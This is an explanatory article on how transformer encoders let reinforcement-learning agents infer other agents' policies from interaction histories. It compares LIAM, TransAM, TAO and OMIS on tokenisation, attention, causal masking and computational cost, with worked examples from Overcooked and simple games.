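# Transformer encoders for modelling other agents in reinforcement learning

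## Inferring another agent's policy from a history of interaction

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward from its environment. When other agents act in the same environment, the best action often depends on what they will do next, which the agent usually has to predict from what they have done so far. Making such predictions is called agent modelling. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, goal or class of behaviour. Many researchers still say "opponent modelling", even when the other agent is a teammate, because much of the early work concerned chess and similar games. One recent family of methods uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models,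 to turn the history into a vector. The agent's own policy then takes this vector, called the agent representation, as an extra input.

A cooking example shows why it helps to infer another agent's policy. An AI agent and a person share a kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they serve, which takes three onions, some cooking time and a dish. One soup is ready, and another pot still needs an onion. The agent faces the unfinished pot, while the person stands near the dishes and the finished soup. Because of the counter layout, the quickest plan is for the person to turn round and add the onion while the agent fetches a dish and delivers the soup. But the person is about to pick up a dish. If the agent expects the person to follow the quickest plan, it keeps walking towards its own dishes, and both end up doing the same job.

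In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how well agents coordinate with people. They trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and then paired them with a stand-in for a human player, a model fitted to recordings of people playing. The self-play agents did very well with themselves but far worse with the stand-in. Agents that had practised with a separately fitted human model did better with the stand-in, which the researchers attributed to the agents adapting to the other cook's play.

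Misjudging a partner can do more harm than misjudging an opponent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative game, it counts on the human to help it reach 8 points, but the human takes the other branch and the agent gets 1. Planning for the worst case is a safe fallback in a zero-sum game, but modelling the opponent can still help, because real players have limitations that a purely cautious plan doesn't exploit.

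### The game and the objective

The usual formal description is the partially observable stochastic game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of world states, rules for how states change, and, for each agent, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and a reward function. At each time step t, every agent receives an observation oₜ, which may be incomplete or noisy, and chooses an action aₜ. The agents' combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then receives a reward rₜ. The kitchen is the special case in which all agents get the same reward. "Partially observable" covers quite different situations. A robot footballer may see the whole pitch and still have to infer a pass from the movement of the ball, while an agent foraging in a grid may see only the squares around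 it.

A policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action a after a history h. The return is the sum of rewards in an episode, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a soup worth 20 points that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 7.3. Since both the world and the policies involve chance, training aims at the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go, weighted by their probabilities. A best response to the other agents' policies is a policy that achieves the highest expected return against them. There may be several: against someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every policy is a best response.

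Two methods that recur in this literature share one training arrangement. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LIAM, which has a recurrent encoder. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *TransAM*, use a transformer instead. In both, the researchers control one agent. The others follow one of M fixed policies, some written by hand and some trained beforehand, and a uniform random draw at the start of each episode decides which. The controlled agent does not see the result of the draw. The objective is

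J(π) = (1/M) Σₘ E[G | π, σₘ]

where σₘ is the m-th policy of the other agents (a joint policy if there are several of them) and E[G | π, σₘ] is the controlled agent's expected return when it follows π in their company.

The agent would maximise this average by playing the best response to each σₘ from the first step, but it does not yet know m. A policy that ignores the history must use one compromise for all M cases. A better policy starts with tolerable behaviour and moves towards the best response to its actual partner as evidence comes in. The rewards it earns while identifying the partner count towards the return like any others.

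A fixed policy does not learn, though it may randomise and react to what happens. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the controlled agent can therefore treat a fixed partner as part of the environment. The probability of the next state after the agent's own action is an average over the partner's possible actions, weighted by the partner's policy. Changing the partner then looks to the agent like a change in the environment's dynamics. With M partners there are M slightly different single-agent problems, and the agent has to work out from its history which one it is in.

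The set of policies need not be small. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) describe each partner in their kitchen by two numbers: how long it must pause between actions when preparing ingredients, and how long when serving. Each number is drawn independently from six values, giving 36 possible training partners.

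### From one action to a sequence

Suppose a partner repeatedly chooses between left and right. It is equally likely at first to be A, which goes left with probability 0.8, or B, which goes left with probability 0.4. After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability of each candidate by the probability that it would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. After one left, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B, so the probability of A is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Tracking the odds is quicker. Each left doubles the odds in favour of A, because A is twice as likely as B to go left, and each right divides them by three, because B goes right with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.2.

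| Observed so far | Odds, A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| Left | 2 : 1 | 0.67 |
| Left, left | 4 : 1 | 0.80 |
| Left, left, right | 4 : 3 | 0.57 |
| Eight lefts and two rights | 256 : 9 | 0.97 |

One action moves the estimate a little, and the next may move it back. Ten actions in A's typical proportions nearly settle the matter.

A more accurate model of the other agent can leave the return unchanged, depending on the rewards. Suppose the controlled agent earns a point whenever it takes the side its partner leaves free. Against A it should always go right, which succeeds 80% of the time, and against B it should always go left, which succeeds 60% of the time. If p is the probability that the partner is A, going right earns 0.4 + 0.4p on average and going left earns 0.6 − 0.4p, so right is better whenever p is above 0.25. The best action is therefore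 the same in every row of the table. Inference changes the agent's behaviour only once the partner has gone right often enough to bring p below 0.25, for example on both of the first two steps. The partner is then probably B, but A also opens with two rights one time in 25, and the agent would then switch to the wrong side for a while. An agent that knew its partner from the start would average 0.7 points a step, compared with 0.6 for one that always goes right.

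The example is simpler than most environments in one respect, because neither partner reacts to anything and so the order of the actions does not matter. In a kitchen, an action is hard to interpret without knowing the situation that prompted it. Two cooks may both fetch onions while the pot is empty and differ only in what they do once the soup is ready. Wallace and colleagues say they use a whole sequence because different policies can look identical over a single step.

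The controlled agent's own actions also affect what it can learn about another agent. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a ten-step Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect at every step. Each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. The other player is either Coop, who always cooperates, or Grim, who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. The two behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent cannot tell them apart from the history. A single defection would reveal which one it faces, but Grim would then defect for the rest of the episode. If the two types are equally likely at the start, the expected return is −9 for opening with cooperation and −13.5 for opening with defection. The agent therefore does better to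 wait until the last step to find out, when Grim can no longer retaliate.

Papoudakis and colleagues point out that if the other agent's actions don't affect what the controlled agent observes, an encoder can do no better than an average over everything the other agent might be doing.

Bayes' rule requires a list of candidate policies and the probability that each assigns to every action. In a partially observable game, the exact calculation also requires the rules by which states change and produce observations, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A learned encoder replaces this calculation by mapping the history to a vector. It learns this mapping by training with many different partners, without being given the candidate policies or their action probabilities. If training succeeds, the vector serves roughly the same purpose as the right-hand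 column in the table.

Papoudakis and colleagues track how an agent's representation changes during one episode of a game in which two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour. The agents exchange messages whose meaning they have to learn. An estimate of the controlled agent's own colour can be read from its representation. At the start, red, green and blue all score about 0.3. By step 7 blue scores highest, although the correct colour is red, and the agent moves towards the blue landmark. After about ten exchanges, evidence from the other agent's reactions has corrected the estimate to red, and the agent turns round. The scores are not true probabilities, and they concern the agent's own colour rather than the other agent's policy, but they change as one would expect of a belief that follows the evidence.

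### Two networks that can read a history

A recurrent network processes the history one step at a time. It keeps a memory, a vector of fixed size, and at each step computes a new memory from the old one and the latest observation. Every step uses the same weights, so an episode can be of any length and each step takes the same amount of computation. The two common designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), contain gates, learned switches that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much to overwrite. In the left-or-right example, the memory would need to hold only one number, the current odds. In harder cases, the network may discard a detail at step 5 that turns out to be important at step 50, and it can't recover that detail from its memory.

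A transformer processes a whole stretch of history at once, as a sequence of tokens. Through attention, each position gathers information from other positions, with weights that depend on their content. The output at the latest step can therefore draw directly on an informative moment many steps back, without relying on a running summary to have preserved it. Wallace and colleagues argue for the transformer because it can pick out the moments that characterise the other agents. However, it cannot use anything that has dropped out of its context window, and a longer window takes more computation. Agent modelling of the TransAM type uses only the encoder half of the original transformer, which was developed for machine translation. The encoder turns an input sequence into a sequence of vectors.

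### Whose history, and where the model sits

Methods differ in the information they use during execution. LIAM and TransAM use only the agent's local trajectory, though during training they also learn to predict the other agents' recorded observations and actions. Papoudakis and colleagues compare LIAM with a variant named FIAM, whose encoder also receives the modelled agents' actual trajectory during execution, and treat FIAM's performance as an indication of the best LIAM could achieve. Wallace and colleagues use a similar reference, the Oracle, which gives the others' observations and actions directly to the policy. In most applications, this information is not available during execution. How much its absence hurts performance depends on the environment. In a cooking task, for example, an agent that can see the whole kitchen already observes much of its partner's behaviour.

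LIAM and TransAM model the other agent with a dedicated encoder that has its own training signal. The alternative is to give the policy a memory, train it only on reward, and let it store whatever helps. Papoudakis and colleagues use such an agent, with only a recurrent policy network, as their lower baseline and call it NAM (for "no agent model"). The name is a little misleading, because the agent's memory may come to model the others anyway.

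Mon-Williams and colleagues show that an agent can learn to model its partner from the task reward alone. They trained a plain GRU agent in Overcooked with partners of varying speed, and gave it an extra action that tells the partner which of two jobs to do. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than on random data. Their accuracy rose during the episode, and rose most for agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them. Agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not direct them stored less about their partners' speeds than agents trained with only one partner. Agents seem to model their partner mainly when they can act on that information.

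The same team also tested agents that could not see their partner and perceived only their own square, their orientation and what they were carrying. With unfamiliar partners, these agents delivered 9.43 soups an episode, against 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. The comparison with the memoryless network overstates the benefit of partner modelling, because an agent with such limited perception also needs memory to keep track of the pot. The gap to the single-partner agent is better evidence, though training with varied partners may also make an agent more robust without it inferring anything about its current partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a way to check for partner modelling without a probe. The researchers query a trained agent for the next state it predicts,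 and use the partner's change of position to work out which action the agent expected.

### The test environments

The same four environments recur in this literature, but their rules often differ between papers, so the reported returns are rarely comparable.

In predator-prey, three predators chase a faster prey, which is the controlled agent. LIAM and TransAM use a version in which the prey gains a point if one predator catches it alone and loses a point if several catch it together. TransAM adds a penalty of 10 for touching the boundary.

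In level-based foraging, two agents collect four food items on a 20 × 20 grid. Each agent and food item has a level. Collecting high-level food takes two agents whose combined level is high enough, while the reward for low-level food goes to whichever agent reaches it first. In the LIAM experiments, the controlled agent sees four squares in each direction, while the agent it models sees the whole grid.

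In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. The TransAM experiments include this task, but the LIAM experiments do not and use the game of hidden colours as their cooperative test.

In Overcooked, agents cook together in a kitchen. In the original version, a soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking and earns 20 points, an episode usually lasts 400 steps, and there are five layouts. How well agents cooperate with strangers, meaning agents they did not train with, depends heavily on the layout. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents independently and compared each agent's scores with its own training partner and with strangers. In the cramped room layout, agents averaged 259 with their training partners and 257 with strangers. In counter circuit, where the efficient method is to pass onions across a counter,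 they averaged 163 and 59. Starting training episodes from a wider range of kitchen situations raised the counter circuit score with strangers to 140, closing much of the gap without ever training different agents together. Many failures with strangers therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than a wrong idea of the partner. TransAM's Overcooked results come only from cramped room, where strangers already cooperate almost as well as training partners. TransAM's partners include hand-written policies and may be harder to cooperate with than Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents, but a high score in that layout is still weak evidence that an agent has inferred its partner's policy.

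OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' successor to Overcooked, limits what each cook sees and can hide the recipe from one of them. Jing and colleagues use it with random starting positions, a recipe that changes after every correct delivery, and a penalty for serving the wrong dish. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) replaces the original grid observations with an image centred on the agent, and tests a single layout in which one cook must infer the dish from the ingredients the other carries. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* (November 2026) still reports results on the original five Overcooked kitchens.

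## Turning an interaction history into tokens

A transformer takes a sequence of vectors of the same length, but an interaction history contains different kinds of data. A reward is a single number, an action is a choice from a short list, and an observation may be a set of coordinates or an image. Each method needs a rule for turning these items into tokens, and the rule determines what the agent must be able to observe about the other agents.

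### Three tokens per step

In TransAM, Wallace and colleagues arrange the controlled agent's own history as triples of the previous reward, the previous action and the current observation (rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). When the agent chooses its next action, the latest triple contains everything that has happened to it since its last choice.

Suppose the agent is foraging with one other agent, and the nearest food takes both of them to collect. Three steps might go like this:

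| Step | Reward | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₀: 0 (placeholder) | a₀: none (placeholder) | o₁: food two squares east, other agent just beyond it |
| 2 | r₁: 0 | a₁: move east | o₂: food one square east, other agent still beside it |
| 3 | r₂: 0 | a₂: collect | o₃: food still there, other agent one square further away |

The transformer receives nine tokens, in order from r₀ to o₃. By step 3 they contain some evidence about the other agent. Both agents stood next to the food, the controlled agent tried to collect it, and the reward was zero, so the other agent did not join in. To infer this, the encoder has to combine the action, the reward and the observations on either side of them.

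TransAM makes each token with a linear map, W x + b, where x is the reward, action or observation written as a list of numbers, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector. Each of the three types has its own W and b, learned along with the rest of the network. The transformer's hidden dimension is 128, so a single reward and a long observation both become 128 numbers.

The same formula has different effects on discrete and continuous items. A discrete action is usually written as a list of zeros with a 1 at the chosen action's position. Multiplying W by this list picks out one column of W, so each action gets its own learned vector, much as each word does in a language model. A reward is one number that scales one learned vector, so the tokens for all possible rewards lie on a straight line. An image usually passes first through convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns.

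Large numbers can make training unstable, so researchers often rescale continuous inputs before applying the linear map. TAO, one of the methods described below, normalises the observations and divides every reward by 100 in a game where returns reach the hundreds.

Another option is to make continuous inputs discrete. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes how the Trajectory Transformer (2021) divides each dimension of the input into discrete values and gives every dimension its own token. An observation of 21 numbers would then take 21 tokens, and a full step that also includes a single-number action and a reward would take 23 instead of three.

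### Where the format comes from, and how it marks time

The three-token format comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded trajectories instead of acting for itself. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer to predict the next action from a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go. The return-to-go is the sum of all rewards from the current step to the end of the episode:

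R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

During training, the return-to-go (the sum of the remaining rewards) is known because the episode is over. At test time, the user sets a target return to specify how well the network should play, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 100 points and the agent earns 20, the next return-to-go is 80.

TransAM adopts the idea of treating a trajectory as a sequence but uses past rewards in place of returns-to-go. Past rewards contain information about the other agents because those agents helped to cause them, whereas a return-to-go is a target chosen by the user and contains no such information.

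Chen and colleagues also mark the order of events by learning one vector for each time step and adding it to all three tokens of that step. Attention computes a weighted sum over tokens that does not depend on their order, so without some mark of time, the network's output would be the same whether the other forager left before or after the attempt to collect the food. A standard transformer gives every token its own position, but here the three tokens share one, and the separate linear maps distinguish the state from the action and the return-to-go.

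The mark counts steps from the start of the episode, so a token keeps the same mark as the context window moves forward. This helps when behaviour depends on the step number, as in the ten-step Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best moment to defect is the last step. However, the network has no trained mark for steps later than any in its training data. Wallace and colleagues do not specify how TransAM marks time or how many steps its window covers.

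The order of whole episodes can matter too. Jing and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compares two methods whose context is the controlled agent's own observations, actions and rewards. Algorithm Distillation trains on records of another agent's learning, with episodes ordered from poor play to good, so that the transformer learns to continue the improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer uses the context only to identify the task, which here includes the teammate's policy, and the context can be in any order.

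### One token or three

A designer can also merge the three items of a step into a single fused token. The simplest way is to join them end to end and apply one linear map. Leaving out the constant b, this gives

W [r, a, o] = W₁r + W₂a + W₃o

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the blocks of W that apply to each item. The fused token is therefore just the sum of three separate tokens.

When a step's observation, action and reward are summed into one fused token, attention has to give the whole step one weight. In the foraging example, an encoder with separate tokens can draw heavily on the action "collect" and the zero reward while largely ignoring the observation that came with them. An encoder with fused tokens must also learn to recover the action and reward from the sum, which is possible because 128 numbers leave plenty of room for one reward and a handful of actions. In cooperative navigation,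 Wallace and colleagues found that separate tokens gave better predictions of the other agents' actions than fused tokens, with similar returns.

The main argument for fusing is that it makes the sequence a third as long. This matters more when the sequence has to cover several episodes, as in TAO.

### What TAO and OMIS need to observe

*Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* (Jing, Li et al., 2024) introduced TAO (Transformer Against Opponents). Its encoder reads the opponent's trajectory rather than the controlled agent's. For each step, TAO takes the opponent's previous action, previous reward and current observation, passes each through its own layer, adds the time mark, and merges the three with another linear layer. A separate part of the network processes the controlled agent's last 20 steps.

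In the foraging example, TAO's token for step 3 would contain the other agent's move east, its reward of zero and the squares it saw. TransAM has to infer these from indirect evidence. But TAO needs access to this information, so Jing and colleagues assume that the agent can collect the opponent's trajectory after each episode.

The assumption is fairly mild in the two games they use. One is a two-player, zero-sum football game on a small grid, so the opponent's reward is the agent's own with the sign reversed. In the other, all agents observe the positions of the landmarks and of each other. The assumption is much stronger in a foraging game where the agent sees only four squares in each direction. The other agent may be out of sight for most of the episode, and the controlled agent's history then contains no record of what the other agent saw or did. Even in full view, an agent that stands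 still may look the same as one that tries to collect food and fails.

Later the same year, Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced OMIS in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*. OMIS requires different information. Its basic unit is a pair (sₜ, a⁻ₜ), where sₜ is the state of the whole game and a⁻ₜ is the opponent's action in that state. OMIS does not need the opponent's observations or rewards, but it does need the full state and the opponent's action at every step while the episode is still running. Jing and colleagues restrict the method to games of perfect information, in which nothing relevant is hidden, and leave other games to future work.

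OMIS reads a sequence with two parts. The first consists of 15 pairs from earlier episodes, which describe the opponent's general style. The second covers the last 20 steps of the current episode in more detail, with tokens for the state, the agent's own action, the opponent's action and the return-to-go. At test time the future rewards are unknown, so OMIS replaces the return-to-go with its own estimate of the state's value. The newest step contributes only its state, because nobody has acted yet. With one opponent, the total is 30 + 19 × 4 + 1 = 107 tokens.

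| | TransAM | TAO | OMIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items describing the other agent | Controlled agent's own reward, action and observation | Opponent's action, reward and observation | State and opponent's action |
| Tokens per step | 3 | 1 | 2 for earlier episodes, 4 for the current one |
| History covered | Last K steps | 20 steps from each of 5 episodes | 5 steps from each of 3 episodes, plus the last 20 steps |
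| Information needed during execution | Own trajectory | Opponent's trajectory, after each episode | Full state and opponent's action, after each step |

These differences make it hard to compare the methods by their returns alone. An agent that receives the opponent's actions has an easier inference problem than one that must deduce them, whatever encoder it uses. In the 2026 benchmark, agents normally get only their own partial view, and a separate test adds the teammate's actions as an input.

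### More than one modelled agent

TransAM's tokens never include the other agents' observations or actions, so its sequence does not grow with the number of agents. Each step takes three tokens, whether the other agents are one forager or three predators. The number of agents affects only the training targets, where the decoder predicts the observations of all the other agents together and a separate action for each.

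OMIS handles several opponents by adding an agent mark to each token, which works like the time mark but identifies whose information the token contains. In predator-prey, it has to model three predators. The TAO experiments model only one opponent, and the method assumes that if there are several, they all follow the same fixed policy. Jing and colleagues note that a larger group would require modelling how its members' behaviour is related.

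One could give every modelled agent its own token at every step. Three agents would then need three times as many tokens as one, and attention would take nine times as much computation.

The Multi-Agent Transformer, from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022), looks similar, but it is designed to control a team whose members all share one network. Its sequence runs across agents within a single time step. The encoder reads the whole team's current observations, and the decoder then chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking account of those already chosen. The sequence contains no past behaviour from which to infer an unfamiliar agent's policy.

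### Why the fragments are consecutive and come from several episodes

TAO and OMIS cannot fit several complete episodes into their windows, so they sample from them. TAO picks five episodes against the same opponent policy, takes 20 consecutive steps from each and joins the fragments. Jing and colleagues say that a style of play shows more clearly over consecutive steps, and that they use several episodes because the same opponent may behave differently from one to the next.

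Two of the hand-written opponents in the TAO experiments illustrate both points. In the game with landmarks, one policy picks a landmark at random at the start of the episode and heads for it throughout. Another also starts towards a random landmark but then goes back and forth between the two, turning each time it arrives. At any single step, both are moving towards a landmark. It would be easy to confuse them given 20 isolated steps, but 20 consecutive steps that include a turn are enough to tell them apart.

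A third policy chooses among the two landmarks and the point halfway between them, then heads for its choice until the episode ends. If it chooses a landmark, it behaves exactly like the first policy for the whole episode, so more data from that episode cannot distinguish the two. If all three choices are equally likely, the probability that it picks a landmark in five episodes in a row is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. Fragments from five episodes would therefore reveal the difference about 87% of the time, provided each is long enough to show where the opponent is heading.

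A sampled fragment can miss the behaviour that distinguishes one opponent from another. Two of the football opponents chase the ball in the same way, but once they have it, one attacks the goal and the other runs away from the controlled agent. A fragment in which the opponent never gets the ball can't distinguish the two. Since an episode can last 100 steps, a 20-step fragment may well leave out the steps when the opponent has the ball.

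TAO's five fragments add up to 100 steps, the same as one full-length episode, so it sees several episodes in less detail instead of one in full. OMIS samples more sparsely. In Overcooked, its 15 pairs come from three 400-step episodes and cover just over 1% of the steps. It gets the rest of its information from the current episode.

*Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (2022) describes an earlier design of this kind for single-agent tasks. The design places a short trajectory segment, sampled from stored episodes, before the agent's recent history. The stored segment identifies the task, and the recent history shows the current situation.

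### The cost of a long history

Attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so a sequence of n tokens requires n² weights. At three tokens per step, a 50-step episode has 150 tokens and requires 22,500 weights. A 400-step Overcooked episode has eight times as many tokens (1,200) and requires 64 times as many weights (1.44 million).

| Steps | Separate tokens | Pairs | Fused tokens | Pairs |
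|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 22,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 1,440,000 | 400 | 160,000 |

Fusing cuts the number of token pairs ninefold. TAO's 100 fused tokens give 10,000 pairs, while 300 separate tokens would give 90,000. The network's total computation falls by a smaller factor, because the layers that process each token individually do only a threefold smaller amount of computation.

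These figures are for one attention head in one layer. TransAM has four layers with four heads each, so a full Overcooked episode would require about 23 million attention weights. The agent also needs a new representation at every step. If the encoder reprocessed the entire history each time, it would process about 193 million pairs per head in each layer over 400 steps. With a window of the last 20 steps, it processes 3,600 pairs per decision and at most 1.44 million over the whole episode, the same as a single pass over the full history.

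A short window limits how sure an agent can become about its partner. In the earlier example of a partner who goes left or right, ten actions in A's typical proportions give odds of about 28 to 1 that the partner is A, and twenty give about 800 to 1. An agent whose window holds only ten actions stays near 28 to 1 however long the game lasts, because each new action pushes out an old one. This limit does no harm if 28 to 1 is enough to choose the right action, and it helps if the partner changes policy, because the outdated evidence disappears.

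The loss is more serious when the informative moments are rare. In Overcooked, a soup takes 20 steps to cook, so a 20-step window may start after the last onion has gone into the pot and end before anyone fetches a dish, missing both of the moments when two cooks are most likely to differ. A partner may also be reacting to something that has already left the window. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Grim cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Once the agent's first defection has left the window, Grim looks exactly like a player who always defects.

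## How the encoder turns tokens into a representation

With a 20-step window, TransAM's encoder would read 60 tokens of 128 numbers each, but the policy takes a single vector that describes the other agents. To produce that vector, the encoder repeatedly updates every token with information from the other tokens, then passes one of the updated tokens to the policy.

### The attention calculation

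A self-attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one position takes from another, and the values are what it takes. For positions i and j, the layer first calculates a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here qᵢ is the query of position i, kⱼ is the key of position j, and d is the number of entries in each. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

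wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Wallace and colleagues write the same calculation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V each have one row per token.

Dividing by √d stops the weights from becoming extreme. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent and have a typical size of 1, a dot product over 32 entries has a typical size of √32, or about 5.7. A gap of 5.7 between two scores would give one token nearly 300 times the weight of the other. Dividing by √32 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7.

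Suppose the foraging agent's history contains one step where it failed to collect food because the other agent did not join in, and two uneventful steps. The query from the latest step gives them scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the value is 1 for the failed attempt and 0 for the other two steps, the output is 0.79. A plain average would weight the steps equally and come to 0.33.

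One revealing moment can therefore dominate the output, but less easily as the history grows. Among 59 uneventful tokens instead of two, a token with a score of 2 gets a weight of only 0.11. It would need a score of about 5.4 to regain a weight of 0.79. Training can produce such scores, but the network has to learn them for histories as long as those it will process in use.

Because the weights add up to 1, attention measures the proportions of different kinds of evidence better than the amount. In the earlier example of a partner who goes left or right, four lefts and one right give odds of about 5 to 1 that the partner is A, while eight lefts and two rights give about 28 to 1. A head that weights all the actions equally produces the same output in both cases because the proportions are the same. To recover the odds, the network also needs the number of actions averaged. A time-step marker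 can supply this number, and later layers can combine it with the average.

### Heads, blocks and depth

Each set of query, key and value matrices forms one attention head. TransAM has four heads per layer and a width of 128, so in the standard design each head works with 32 numbers, and the layer joins the four results into a vector of 128. Each head can weight the tokens differently. In the foraging game, one head might give most weight to recent sightings of the other agent and another to failed attempts to collect food, whereas a single head would have to cover both with one set of weights.

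A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Residual connections add each layer's output to its input, and layer normalisation keeps the values in a stable range. TransAM stacks four such blocks.

The foraging example shows why one block may not be enough. The zero reward is informative only together with the action and observations around it. In a single attention layer, the reward token's weight depends on its own content and the query, so the layer cannot use the surrounding events to give this zero more weight than any other. In the first of two blocks, the reward token gathers information from the neighbouring action and observation, and the feed-forward network can turn the combination into a signal that the other agent failed to help. In the second block, the latest observation's query can then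 give high weight to any token with that signal.

These encoders are small. TransAM's four blocks contain about 790,000 weights if their feed-forward layers are 512 wide, the common choice of four times the model width of 128. Jing and colleagues' TAO encoder has three single-head blocks of width 32, with about 37,000 weights in total. OMIS uses blocks of the same size. Wallace and colleagues do not compare different numbers of blocks or heads, so their results don't show whether TransAM needs four of each.

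### Which steps each position can use

Each position in a bidirectional transformer can use information from the whole sequence, while a causal transformer limits each position to itself and earlier ones. The causal transformer does this with a mask that sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

Suppose the failed attempt comes third in the sequence, and the query from the second position gives the three moments scores of 0, 0 and 2. Without a mask, the second position takes 79% of its information from an event that has not happened yet. With the mask, it divides its attention equally between the first two moments. During play, the third moment does not exist at step 2, so a network trained without a mask would also have to divide its attention between the first two, which is a different calculation from the one it learned.

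The problem is worse if the later steps contain the answer to the training task. TransAM learns by predicting what the other agents currently observe and do. If the other forager moves east at step 5, the controlled agent may see it one square further east at step 6. An encoder that can use step 6 to represent step 5 can identify the move from that change in position. Its training error falls, but it has not learned to infer the move from past behaviour, and during play the next observation is not yet available. The controlled agent's policy would also get worse, because it would be trained on representations containing information the agent lacked when it acted.

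A causal mask prevents this leak. A bidirectional encoder can also avoid it by processing a separate window ending at each step and using only the output at the last position, since the window then contains no later steps.

Wallace and colleagues describe TransAM as an encoder-only model, cite the bidirectional language model BERT as an example, and write that attention covers the whole sequence. They do not state whether they use a mask, or whether training uses only the last position of each window. They find that TransAM's predictions improve as an episode goes on. If every position had access to the whole episode, one would expect good predictions from the start, so the improvement is some evidence that later steps did not leak into earlier predictions during testing, but weaker evidence about how they trained the network.

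TAO's encoder is based on GPT-2 and uses a causal mask. It reads finished episodes, so bidirectional attention would not have used any information unavailable during play. Jing and colleagues use almost the same three-block GPT-2 network in OMIS but call it a decoder. In this literature, "encoder" often describes a network's purpose rather than its attention pattern. Some designs mix causal and bidirectional attention. *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) describes a trajectory encoder in which the tokens of the original trajectory can attend to all others, while a causal mask applies among the tokens that form the compressed version.

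Causal attention also saves computation during play. Earlier outputs do not change when a new step arrives, so a program can store the old keys and values and calculate only the new positions. For a 400-step Overcooked episode with three tokens per step, this cuts the number of query-key pairs per head in each layer from 193 million to about 0.72 million. The saving is harder to get with a sliding window, because in a deep network the stored keys and values may still contain information from steps that have left the window. Removing that information completely requires recalculating them.

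### From many outputs to one representation

After the last block there is still one output per token. TransAM uses the output at the latest observation. The policy receives this vector together with the observation itself:

π(aₜ | oₜ, Eₜ)

where Eₜ is the encoder's output at observation oₜ. Wallace and colleagues leave out the outputs at the reward and action tokens because adding them brought little benefit. The information in those tokens is not lost, since the latest observation can draw on it through attention.

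The encoder's latest output describes both the other agents' policy and the current situation. It starts as the token for the current observation, and each block adds to it through the residual connection. The representation therefore changes from step to step even if the other agents' policy is fixed and the encoder has already identified it. Having both kinds of information in one vector is convenient for choosing an action, but it makes vectors from different steps of an episode harder to compare, because two of them may differ only in where the agents were standing.

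Averaging the outputs over the whole trajectory reduces these momentary differences and keeps what the steps have in common. TAO does this in the first stage of training to obtain one vector that characterises an opponent's policy. *Divergent Paths* (2026) also uses averaging, to predict whether a language-model agent will succeed at a task. It averages a transformer's outputs over the first part of the attempt and compares the result with the average vectors of successful and failed attempts. The drawback during play is that an average responds slowly. After 50 steps, the newest output makes up only 2% of the average, though that output may itself summarise much of the earlier history.

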